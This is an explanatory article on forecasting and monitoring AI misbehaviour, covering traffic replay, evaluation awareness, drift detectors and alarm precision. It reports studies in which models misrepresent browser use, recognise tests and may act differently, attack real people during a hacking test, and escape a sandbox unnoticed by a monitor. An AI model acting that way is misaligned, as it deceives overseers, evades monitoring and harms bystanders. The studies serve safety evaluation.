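The study covers 20 kinds of misbehaviour and about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The main test was on GPT-5.4. The team fixed its forecasts before looking at the results from real use, although the forecasts included a method change made after the release.

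The replays were good at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. When the rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, they predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that caused trouble in the past, did so in 7 of 13. Those prompts also came from real users, but they were chosen for their difficulty, so they were not a representative sample.

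Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. Overall, the replays were no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model, and they came closer to the actual rate for only 11 of the 20 kinds. They did better on the kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer for 8 of 11. Replay is therefore most useful when the new model behaves differently from the previous one, which is also when a team most needs a forecast.

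The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the rate in use was 35.2, about 21 times as high. For a service with 10 million requests a day, the forecast would be 170 cases a day and the actual number 3,520. They attribute most of the error to differences between the replay software and the live service, and estimate that without those differences their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

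Agents are harder to replay because their tools depend on the outside world. A replayed refund agent needs the order system as it was during the original conversation, and letting an unreleased model use the live system could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools for OpenAI's internal coding agent. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was then, records of earlier tool results and read-only access to network services. A third model tried to tell the real runs from the simulated ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. When the imitating model had none of these resources, the rate was 11.6%.

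A team without its own records can start with public ones. Williams and colleagues' estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average when they used WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and by a factor of 1.75 when they used recent traffic. Recent traffic also becomes outdated, because people may ask a more capable model for different things.

Replay makes the sample more realistic, but it can still miss rare failures. A million replayed conversations have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. The team also registered a prediction that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of traffic, and its audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found none. At 10 million requests a day, a problem just below that threshold would still occur about 300 times a day.

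### When a model recognises a test

Realistic inputs can also reduce the risk that a model recognises a test and behaves differently. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own conversations came from tests or from real use. It identified 99% to 100% of the ordinary tests, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones.

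These figures measure what the model can tell when asked. The team separately studied how often it thinks about being tested without being asked, by reading its written reasoning. Reasoning about how the model was being overseen or scored appeared in 62% to 76% of runs in tests designed to reveal scheming or cheating, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported a higher figure for a newer model in December 2026. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on AISI's tests of several companies' models. In 96% of runs in one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. This figure does not measure how often the model decided that it was in a test, or whether it then acted differently.

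The worst case would be a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test. If it were suspicious in 96% of 10,000 clean tests, only the other 400 would be evidence of how it behaves in use. The upper limit on the failure rate would then rise from 0.03% to 0.75%, or from 3,000 failures a day to 75,000.

It is uncertain how close current models come to this. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. Anthropic tries to measure this influence by examining a model's internal activity and scoring how far the awareness shaped a choice. By this measure, awareness shaped a choice in 43% of audit conversations with Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect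 of evaluation awareness*. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. A team could estimate both by running the same scenarios with and without obvious signs of a test.

Each version would need a new measurement, because training can change how often a model suspects it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a training run in which the rate rose from 2% at an early stage to 20.6% at a late one.

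A model can also behave worse when it suspects it is being tested. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

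If pre-release tests are less informative, monitoring matters more, but a monitor can receive every input and still miss failures. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In one experiment, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, a version of Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, 凤凰网科技 reports, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of them overall. The monitor caught nearly all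 the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

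## Monitoring a running system for change

After release, a team can no longer choose the system's inputs, but it can compare the system's recent behaviour with its earlier behaviour. According to *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026), the question in deployment is more "Has the system's behavior changed?" than whether one answer is good.

### Setting up a monitor

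Suppose a refund agent handles 10,000 conversations a day. Its team has six decisions to make, in this order.

1. Choose the quantity to watch. The team reduces each conversation to a number, such as 1 if the agent decided the claim wrongly and 0 if it decided correctly.
2. Choose the reference period. The system must have worked properly during this period, which should be long enough to include ordinary variation such as weekends.
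3. Decide how to sample and label. Staff might check 100 conversations a day, picked at random. Checking only complaints would overstate the failure rate.
4. Choose a test that compares new results with the reference.
5. Set the alarm threshold. A lower threshold catches a change sooner but raises more false alarms.
6. Decide the response before the first alarm. Xie's options include recalibrating the system, switching to a fallback, calling in human reviewers and suspending a feature.

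### Changes in inputs, outputs and quality

The choice of quantity determines whether the team needs labels, meaning correct answers to compare with the system's own.

| What changes | Example | Needs labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | More customers write in Spanish | No |
| Outputs | The agent refuses 12% of claims, up from 8% | No |
| Measured quality | The agent decides 5% of claims wrongly, up from 1% | Yes |

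Inputs and outputs are easy to monitor, but a change in them may be harmless. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 94 studies, gives the example of a shopping site where visits from younger users suddenly drop. The drift alert would be the same for three different causes. The site may be running a campaign aimed at older shoppers, in which case the team can wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger users behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or a software change may have corrupted the data.

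Quality can also fall while inputs and outputs look normal. If a company changes its refund policy, for example, customers may send the same kinds of claims and the agent may refuse the same share of them, so only labels based on the new policy would reveal the wrong decisions.

An overall average can hide a serious failure in one subgroup. If the failure rate rises from 1% to 20% for a language used in 2% of conversations, the overall rate rises only from 1% to 1.38%. Leest and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring subgroups as well, although each extra subgroup adds another chance of a false alarm.

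### Two ways to compare periods

The population stability index (PSI), which comes from credit scoring, compares how items are spread over a set of bins. If pᵢ is the share of items in bin i during the reference period and qᵢ is the share now, then

PSI = Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ) · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

Suppose 50% of conversations used to be short, 30% medium and 20% long, and the shares are now 40%, 35% and 25%. The three bins contribute 0.022, 0.008 and 0.011, so the PSI is 0.041.

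A common rule treats a population stability index (PSI) below 0.10 as little change and a PSI of 0.25 or more as a significant change that requires action. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) gives limits of 0.02 and 0.10 instead. Any fixed limit is also a problem because the PSI that chance alone produces depends on the number of items and bins, as *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) discusses.

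*Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) corrects for this. With n items in the reference and m in the new batch, the team multiplies the PSI by nm/(n + m). Without drift, the result follows a chi-square distribution, whose 5% limit is 6.0 for three bins and 16.9 for ten. In the example, the result is 4.1 for a reference of 10,000 conversations and a batch of 100, a difference that chance could easily explain. With 10,000 conversations in each period, the result is 206, which is too large to be chance.

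The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test needs no bins. It suits quantities with a natural order, such as the number of messages in a conversation. Let F(x) be the share of items at or below x. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two periods:

D = maxₓ |F_reference(x) − F_new(x)|.

If 60% of conversations used to have six messages or fewer and 72% do now, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D is at least 0.12. The 5% limit for D is about 1.36 · √((n + m)/(nm)), where n and m are the sizes of the two samples. The limits for both D and the population stability index (PSI) fall quickly as the batch grows. These figures apply when the reference is much larger than the batch and, for the PSI, when there are ten bins.

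| Items in the new batch | Average PSI without drift | 5% limit for PSI | 5% limit for D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 200 | 0.045 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.043 |
| 10,000 | 0.0009 | 0.0017 | 0.014 |

With 10,000 items, both tests pick up changes far too small to matter. A busy service should therefore also set a minimum size of change, as AgentAssay does when it compares two versions.

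### Why repeating a test fails

A drift test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm on a day without drift. Over 30 such days, if the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

Monitoring several quantities creates more chances for a false alarm. In a synthetic check, *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) combined 12 unrelated signals, using thresholds that had produced no false alarms on two healthy series. On new healthy data, the combined monitor had a false-alarm rate of 98.5%. Overlapping time windows do not prevent false alarms. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) reports that a rolling test of an automated judge raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams.

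The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 14 features, each test is allowed a rate of 0.36% instead of 5%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm that day to at most 5%, but it makes real changes harder to detect. For a typical two-sided test, a change that a single test would detect 80% of the time would be detected only about 46% of the time. Correcting for the number of days as well would lower the detection rate further.

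Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured false alarms for five detectors. Each ran for 30 simulated days on batches drawn from one fixed set of census records, so any alarm was false. To test detection, Singh separately raised the ages in the data gradually over ten days. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and least-squares density difference (LSDD) measure a distance between whole distributions. Adversarial validation trains a classifier to distinguish new data from the reference. The results are averages over five repetitions, and the detection rates are for batches of 200.

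| Detector | False-alarm days of 30, batches of 50 | False-alarm days of 30, batches of 200 | Drift days flagged, 5-year shift | Drift days flagged, 20-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI, alarm at 0.2 | 30 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 8% | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |

The PSI raised an alarm every day with batches of 50, where chance alone produces an average value close to the alarm limit of 0.2. With batches of 100, chance in evenly filled bins explains only some of the false alarms. Singh counted 29 alarm days, but the chi-square formula predicts about 7, even if any of the 14 features could set off the alarm. Sparse or empty bins are a likely cause, because the logarithm in the PSI becomes very large when a bin's share of the data is close to zero. MMD had few false alarms, but it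 also missed every shift, at least with its default settings.

Singh concludes that the Bonferroni correction reduces false alarms but also lowers sensitivity. The detailed results don't measure this loss, because they give no detection rates with the correction. They also give the same false-alarm counts with and without it. Testing fourteen unrelated features at 5% each would produce a false alarm on about half of all days, but the supposedly uncorrected KS test raised alarms far less often. The software may therefore have applied a correction in both cases. The fall from 80% to 46% in the earlier calculation is a better guide to the loss of sensitivity.

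### Page's cumulative sum

A daily test also discards useful evidence, because it ignores what happened the day before. A failure rate that is slightly too high may never produce a significant result on any single day, even if it stays high for a month. The statistician E. S. Page published a method in 1954 that accumulates the evidence, the cumulative sum or CUSUM:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ln(f₁(xₙ) / f₀(xₙ))).

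Here f₀(x) is the probability of observation x before the change, and f₁(x) is its probability afterwards. Wald's test for a release gate uses the same kind of score, but Page's score never falls below zero, so months of good results can't cancel out a recent run of failures.

A score for detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 5% adds ln(0.05/0.01) = 1.61 for each failure and subtracts 0.04 for each success. While the rate is 1%, the successes keep bringing the score back towards zero. Once the rate rises to 5%, the score increases by an average of 0.0413 per observation.

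A CUSUM's average run length is the average number of observations before a false alarm if nothing changes, and its detection delay is the average number between a change and the alarm. An alarm threshold of b gives an average run length of at least eᵇ and a delay of roughly b divided by the CUSUM's average rise per observation after the change.

| Average run length, at least | Alarm threshold | Approximate delay |
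|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 167 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 223 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 335 |

Making false alarms a thousand times rarer therefore only doubles the delay. Small changes take many more observations to detect. With an average run length of 10,000, detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,350, even with a CUSUM designed for that change. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that no other method can do much better when false alarms have to be very rare and the distributions before and after the change are known.

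A CUSUM threshold that is too low can cause false alarms. In one example, the average of some noisy data rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, too little to see in a plot. The CUSUM raises an alarm 60 observations later with a threshold of 2, but lowering the threshold to 1 causes a false alarm at observation 112, before the change.

A long average run length makes false alarms rarer but doesn't prevent them. At 100 labelled conversations a day, an average run length of 10,000 means a false alarm about every 100 days.

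### Betting against a low failure rate

An anytime-valid test offers a stronger guarantee because it limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the team checks the results. One way to build such a test is to bet against the claim that the system is healthy, as *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) describes.

Suppose the claim is "the failure rate is at most 1%". The team starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. After each labelled conversation, it multiplies its wealth by

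1 + 4(x − 0.01),

where x is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A failure multiplies wealth by 4.96, and a success multiplies it by 0.96. At a true failure rate of 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 4.96 + 0.99 × 0.96 = 1, so the bet is fair. At lower rates, the team loses money on average.

The alarm sounds when wealth reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, a gambler in a fair or unfavourable game who never goes into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. If the failure rate never exceeds 1%, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however long the monitor runs.

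The alarm sounds if two failures occur in the first 7 conversations, three in the first 47 or four in the first 87. If the true failure rate is 5%, the logarithm of wealth grows by an average of 0.0413 per conversation. *Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests* (2025) proves that ln 20 divided by this rate, about 73 conversations, is a lower limit on the average detection time. The actual average is about 88, because the failure that triggers the alarm usually takes wealth well past 20.

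The harm done in that time depends on how quickly the team labels conversations. At 10 labels a day, 88 observations take almost nine days. A service with 10,000 conversations a day and a 5% failure rate would have about 4,400 failures before the alarm. At 100 labels a day, it would have about 440.

For a true rate of 5%, the factor 4 is close to the Kelly bet, which makes wealth grow as fast as possible for a chosen alternative. *Adaptive clinical trials based on design-optimal e-values with automatic curtailment* (2026) gives a formula for this bet, by which the gambler should risk (0.05 − 0.01)/(1 − 0.01), or about 4%, of current wealth on each observation.

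With this choice, wealth tends to shrink when the true failure rate is below about 2.5%, so the monitor may never detect a rise from 1% to 2%. The team can guard against this by putting half its starting wealth on a more cautious bet designed for 2%. Detecting a rate of 5% would then take about 89 observations by the simple formula, instead of 73, and detecting 2% would take about 940.

### When the change comes late

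The figure of 73 observations assumes that the failure rate is already 5% when the bet begins. If the rate instead stays at 1% for the first 1,000 observations and then jumps to 5%, detection takes much longer. The bet is fair during those first 1,000 observations, but a few lucky runs account for most of the average wealth, so typical wealth falls to about 0.00000000003. Climbing from there to 20 takes about 660 observations after the jump.

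Restarting the bet helps. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) describes a simple version in which the gambler starts again with 1 whenever wealth has fallen below 1. The logarithm of the gambler's wealth is then almost exactly Page's CUSUM for a rise from 1% to 5%.

Restarting weakens the guarantee because each new start is another chance for a false alarm. An alarm level of 20 guarantees only an average run length of at least 20 observations, which is too short to be useful for most services. Raising the level to 10,000 raises that minimum to 10,000 observations.

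A team that wants to keep the 5% lifetime limit can start a new bet at every observation and divide the original money among the bets. The bet that starts at observation t might get 1/(t(t + 1)) of the money, since these shares add up to 1. Later bets start with less money, so they must grow more. This table compares the three methods for the jump at observation 1,000.

| Method | Guarantee against false alarms | Approximate delay |
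|---|---|---|
| One bet, alarm at 20 | At most a 5% chance, ever | 660 |
| New bets with shrinking shares, alarm at 20 | At most a 5% chance, ever | 410 |
| Restart below 1, alarm at 10,000 | At least 10,000 observations on average | 220 |

With shrinking shares, the delay grows slowly as the change comes later, and would be about 740 observations for a change after a million. The restart method keeps the delay about the same however late the change comes.

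*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) presents PITMonitor, which uses these shrinking shares. It applies to models that predict a probability distribution, such as the range of likely delivery times. Once the real outcome is known, the monitor records where it fell in the predicted distribution. A delivery later than 90% of the predicted times scores 0.9. The monitor ranks each new score among the earlier ones and bets that some ranks will be more common than others. In a stable system, every rank is equally likely, so these bets make no money on average.

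Farran tested it on 10,000 artificial data streams, each with 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after. ADWIN, an older detector, compares the earlier and later parts of a window of recent results and drops the earlier part when they differ.

| Result | PITMonitor | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| Changes detected | 96.2% | 99.1% |
| False alarm before the change | 3.8% | 0.9% |
| Average delay, sudden change | 77 | 27 |
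| Average delay, gradual change | 189 | 27 |
| Average delay, change that begins in part of the inputs and spreads | 1,919 | 115 |

For both detectors, the first two figures add up to 100%, so each caught every change unless a false alarm had already stopped it. ADWIN was better on every measure. PITMonitor's advantage is that its limit on false alarms is guaranteed for streams of any length, whereas ADWIN's false-alarm rate of 0.9% applies to 2,500 observations and would rise on longer streams. The test also shows the danger of default settings, under which the Page–Hinkley detector, a relative of CUSUM, raised a false alarm on 99.6% of streams.

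PITMonitor can miss a change that follows a long stable period, because its betting pattern adapts slowly by then and the new scores gradually become part of the history it uses for comparison. It also alarms when a model's predictions improve, so someone has to check whether they got better or worse.

### When observations depend on one another

Anytime-valid guarantees depend on assumptions about the data, such as PITMonitor's assumption that the scores of a stable system are independent. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested a similar monitor on real data. It tracked the errors of a system that corrected forecasts of quantities such as electricity use and road traffic. The monitor raised alarms in all 135 runs, whereas the 5% limit would have allowed alarms in about 7 if the assumptions had held.

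The same software alarmed in at most 1 of 60 runs on artificial data that met the assumptions, so a bug is unlikely to have caused the alarms on the real data. In the real data, each forecast error resembled the ones before it, partly because successive forecasts covered almost the same period. Han and Qu do not claim that the real data were free of drift, so some alarms may have been correct. But when they fed the whole system artificial data without drift, it alarmed in all 60 runs, because its own adjustments changed the errors over time. Restarting detectors did no better on the real data, even with an alarm level of 100,000.

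Each alarm automatically made the system adapt faster, and during a disturbance in the weather data, this made its error 12 times as large as without the monitor. Han and Qu recommend running a monitor on clean data and counting its alarms before relying on its guarantee.

The bet on the refund agent assumes only that the chance of failure never exceeds 1%, given everything that has happened so far. This is a weaker assumption than independence, but clusters of failures can still violate it. If a payment provider goes down for an hour, two failures among seven sampled conversations could set off the alarm, even though the failure rate for the month is far below 1%. Spreading a random sample over the whole day makes such an alarm less likely, but it also makes the outage harder to spot.

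### What one conversation can reveal

Some failures build up within a single conversation, where there are few observations and no healthy period to compare them against. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, studied these failures in 100-turn conversations where a model had to keep track of something, such as the stock in several warehouses. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last twenty, and two other models declined similarly. All three were small or older, and stronger models might stay accurate for longer.

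Signals that can be computed without knowing the correct answers gave little warning. For GPT-4o-mini, the similarity between repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98 while accuracy fell sharply, and a measure of logical coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. A model that has the wrong stock figure can still reason from it consistently over many turns.

Şenol also replayed results from an earlier experiment with 48 mathematics tasks, in which including the model's earlier replies in a session had lowered accuracy. Partway through a replay, the data switched from sessions without those replies to sessions with them. The thresholds allowed false alarms in 5% of replays without a switch, and the best combination of signal and detector caught only 6.7% of the switches.

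Part of the difficulty is the small number of observations. Suppose a monitor averages correctness over the last W turns of m conversations. With a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, the smallest drop it can detect is about

(1.645 · σ₀ + 0.84 · σ₁) / √(mW),

where σ = √(p(1 − p)), using the accuracy p before the drop for σ₀ and after it for σ₁. Şenol calculated this for an initial accuracy of 80% and a window of 20 turns, and also simulated the detectors from the study. The results are in percentage points.

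| Conversations pooled | Smallest detectable drop, one look | Smallest detectable drop, 67 looks | Drop the simulated detectors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 38 | About 50 |
| 6 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| 18 | 5 | 9 | 10 |

Pooling conversations therefore helps a lot, but these figures depend on someone knowing which answers are correct. Pooling would not help with a signal that stays steady while accuracy falls. For tasks like these, prevention worked better than monitoring. When Şenol replaced the conversation history with a correct summary of the current state, accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher.

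### Correcting cheap labels with a few human ones

Labels are the main expense in monitoring quality. A language model can judge every conversation cheaply, but its errors may be systematic, and judging more conversations does not remove them. Human reviewers are more reliable but can check only a few conversations. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) presents GLIDE, a software library that combines human and model labels.

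The method uses a random sample of conversations that both the judge and the human reviewers have labelled. The estimated failure rate is

human rate in the sample + λ · (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in the sample).

The weight λ determines how much the judge's labels affect the estimate. At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the human labels. At λ = 1, it is the judge's overall rate, corrected by the average difference between human and judge labels in the sample.

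Suppose the judge flags 4.5% of 10,000 conversations. In a sample of 200, it flags 10, or 5%, while the reviewers find 6 real failures, or 3%. The judge caught five of the six and wrongly flagged five others. With λ = 1, the estimate is 3% + (4.5% − 5%) = 2.5%. This is no more precise than using the human labels alone, because the judge and reviewers disagree on six conversations, and that number varies between samples about as much as the number of failures does. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 2.75%, and it is about as precise as an estimate from 330 human labels alone. GLIDE chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible.

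Merad and colleagues tested the library on 568 conversations between users and AI agents in which experts had already labelled the agents' behaviour safe or unsafe. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled 65.5% of them unsafe, while the experts labelled 52.5% unsafe. After correction, 100 expert labels gave the same precision as 143 to 157 without the judge. Unsafe behaviour was common in this set, so the saving could be different for a service where failures are rare.

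The correction is valid even with a poor judge, although the estimate is less precise. But the labelled sample must come from the same period and mix of conversations as the rest. For example, human labels from March can't correct a judge's scores in June if customers' requests have changed since.

GLIDE can also monitor a failure rate from batch to batch. After each batch, it updates the average rate since monitoring began and calculates a lower limit for that average that remains valid under repeated checking. It raises an alarm when this limit exceeds a level the team set in advance. Each batch needs at least about 50 human labels. In simulations, adding the judge's labels led to earlier detection than using human labels alone, without using more of the false-alarm allowance.

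Late changes are a problem here too, because the average includes the whole history. Suppose the alarm level is 2%, and the failure rate jumps from 1% to 5%. If the jump follows 10 stable weeks, the average exceeds 2% in the fourth week after it, even with perfect labels and no random sampling error. If it follows 50 stable weeks, the average doesn't exceed 2% until the 17th week after the jump. Averaging only the most recent batches keeps the monitor sensitive to new changes.

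## Weighing false alarms before and after release

A file scanner has an error rate per file. Its false alarms arrive when someone submits files and end once the team has dealt with them. A check on live use has an error rate per request or per day, so its false alarms continue for as long as the service runs. To compare the two rates, a team has to convert them into a common unit, such as alarms per day or hours of review.

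Converting a false-positive rate to alarms per hour can change how acceptable it looks. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) describes a system that detects hidden road hazards by sound and warns the driver. When its designers allowed false positives in 1% of short stretches of sound, it raised 58 false alarms per hour of safe driving, and at 5% it raised 262. Even the lower figure is about one alarm a minute, which no driver would tolerate, though both figures are rough because the safe recordings lasted only about six minutes.

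### How many alarms are right

Precision depends on the prevalence of real problems (π), the check's sensitivity (s) and its false-positive rate (f):

precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

The table applies this formula to two file scanners, with the error rates reported for PickleScan and DITTO, and to a hypothetical rule that flags live requests.

| Check | Items checked | Real problems | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Alarms | Share that are right |
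|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 10,000 files | 3 | 56% | 25.1% | 2,511 | 0.07% |
| DITTO | 10,000 files | 3 | 100% | 0.7% | 73 | 4% |
| Request rule | 10 million requests a day | 10 | 95% | 0.1% | 10,010 a day | 0.1% |

At five minutes per alarm, the PickleScan alarms take about 209 hours to review and the DITTO alarms about six. The request rule has a far lower false-positive rate than either scanner, but reviewing its alarms takes 834 hours every day, which is full-time work for about 104 people.

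The PickleScan figures come from different samples. The prevalence and the 56% come from the survey by Ali and Case, and the 25.1% comes from the harmless files that Qin and colleagues tested. With the 6% false-positive rate that Ali and Case measured, PickleScan would raise about 640 alarms, and 0.3% of them would be correct.

Precision can be much higher on a benchmark than in use, because benchmarks often contain a larger share of malicious files. In the Kellas collection, where a quarter of the files are malicious, 83% of PickleScan's alarms were correct. With the same sensitivity and false-positive rate but only 3 malicious files in 10,000, 0.4% would be correct. A team should therefore take these two rates from the benchmark and recalculate precision using the share of malicious files it expects among its own.

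### Axelsson's argument

This reasoning entered computer security through intrusion detection, the search for break-ins in computer logs. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small network that produces a million log records a day. Each break-in leaves traces in about ten records, so the detector examines 100,000 groups of ten, two of which contain a break-in.

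If the detector catches both and flags one harmless group in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms are correct. For two thirds to be correct, it can flag only one harmless group in 100,000. Sensitivity affects this share much less. At that false-positive rate, catching 70% of break-ins instead of all of them lowers the share of correct alarms only from about 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness more than its ability to recognise attacks.

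Axelsson assumed these frequencies but compared the resulting requirement with published tests. Several detectors had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. The best detector that searched for listed attack patterns, much as a file scanner does, came close to the requirement. However, detectors of this type caught far fewer attacks when tested on ones that were new to them.

Later measurements show a similar imbalance. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) cites a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% corresponded to real attacks. Another 49% correctly matched the rule's pattern but had a legitimate business explanation. Better pattern matching would not have removed those alerts, because the pattern also occurs in ordinary work.

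### Deterministic checks can still be wrong

A deterministic gate has no random variation, but it can still raise false alarms. Fickling flagged nearly every harmless file in the DITTO benchmark and would flag the same files again on a second scan. In Qin and colleagues' survey, all 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" were harmless, and most were YOLO models that used getattr legitimately. DITTO's verdicts can vary between runs, but it raised far fewer false alarms than these fixed rules.

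The claim is correct for a narrow enough question. A program can determine without error whether a file's hash has changed or whether the file imports getattr. False alarms occur when the team treats the import as evidence of malice.

Repeatable errors are in some ways easier to manage than random ones. A reviewer can clear a harmless file once and store the decision with the file's hash. Before introducing a new rule, the team can run it over all the files already in use and see exactly which ones it would block.

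But a deterministic scanner also repeats its misses. PickleScan would miss the same 18 of the 41 malicious models from Ali and Case's survey each time it ran with the same rules. Ali and Case assume that an attacker can test a file with public scanners before uploading it. If the scanner is deterministic and both sides use the same version and rules, a file that passes on the attacker's machine will also pass on the team's.

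Fresh data can correct a monitor's random errors. If a fault persists and a daily test has a 30% chance of detecting it, ten independent tests have a 97% chance of detecting it at least once. A false alarm caused by an unlucky sample will probably disappear with the next sample, much as a flaky test tends to pass when repeated.

The team can use this by waiting for a second flag before acting. Suppose a million users each send ten of the 10 million daily requests. If errors are independent, the request rule will flag about 10,000 harmless requests, but only about 45 harmless users will be flagged at least twice. If two attackers send five harmful requests each, the rule will almost certainly flag both of them at least twice, and about 4% of the users flagged at least twice will be attackers. If ten attackers send one harmful request each, the team will miss nearly all of them by waiting for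 a second flag. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* studies waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal, which is costly, or ignoring them all, which makes the detector useless.

Fresh data does not correct systematic errors, such as those of a biased judge model. Over three runs, DITTO raised 20 false alarms. In 7 of them, the language model's verdict contradicted its reasoning, so another run might have corrected it. The other 13 were systematic errors, because the model had too little information to establish that the file was harmless, and repeating the question would not supply it.

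### What happens to waived alarms

Waiving a false alarm saves people from having to clear it repeatedly, but the waiver can stay in place after the reason for it is gone. Dhananjeyan and U studied nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of rules that search computer logs for signs of attack. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion. One rule raised an alarm whenever Microsoft's Defender antivirus program upgraded itself, so a maintainer made the rule ignore actions by machine accounts.

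Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years later, and they lasted just as long on rules that were the collection's only protection against a technique. Dhananjeyan and U suggest that people usually review a rule because it raised an alarm, and an exclusion removes that prompt.

Attackers can also exploit some exclusions. Of the exclusions that named a file or folder, 64.1% would apply to any ordinary program that used a suitable filename. These figures come from an automated classifier, whose labels matched hand labels on 83% of the exclusions it identified.

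The safest waiver for a model file applies to one hash, because any change to the file cancels the waiver. A waiver for every file that imports getattr would save more work, but it would also cover a malicious file that used the function later. If a team needs such a broad waiver, it can set an expiry date so that someone has to review it again.

### When to block

Low precision does not by itself make an alarm worthless, since one prevented disaster can pay for many false alarms. Let p be the chance that a flagged item is really harmful, H the cost of letting a harmful item through, and D the cost of blocking a sound one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

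pH > (1 − p)D, or p > D / (D + H).

With invented costs, the rule gives these thresholds for the two file scanners:

| Cost of blocking a sound file | Cost of admitting a malicious file | Block if p exceeds | PickleScan flag, p = 0.07% | DITTO flag, p = 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $1,000,000 | 0.05% | Block | Block |
| $5,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.5% | Do not block | Block |
| $500 | $100,000 | 0.5% | Do not block | Block |
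| $5,000 | $100,000 | 4.8% | Do not block | Do not block |

The threshold rises with a longer delay and falls with greater harm. The values of p here are averages over all of a scanner's flags. A call to run a system command is stronger evidence than an import of getattr, so the team should estimate p separately for each type of flag where it can.

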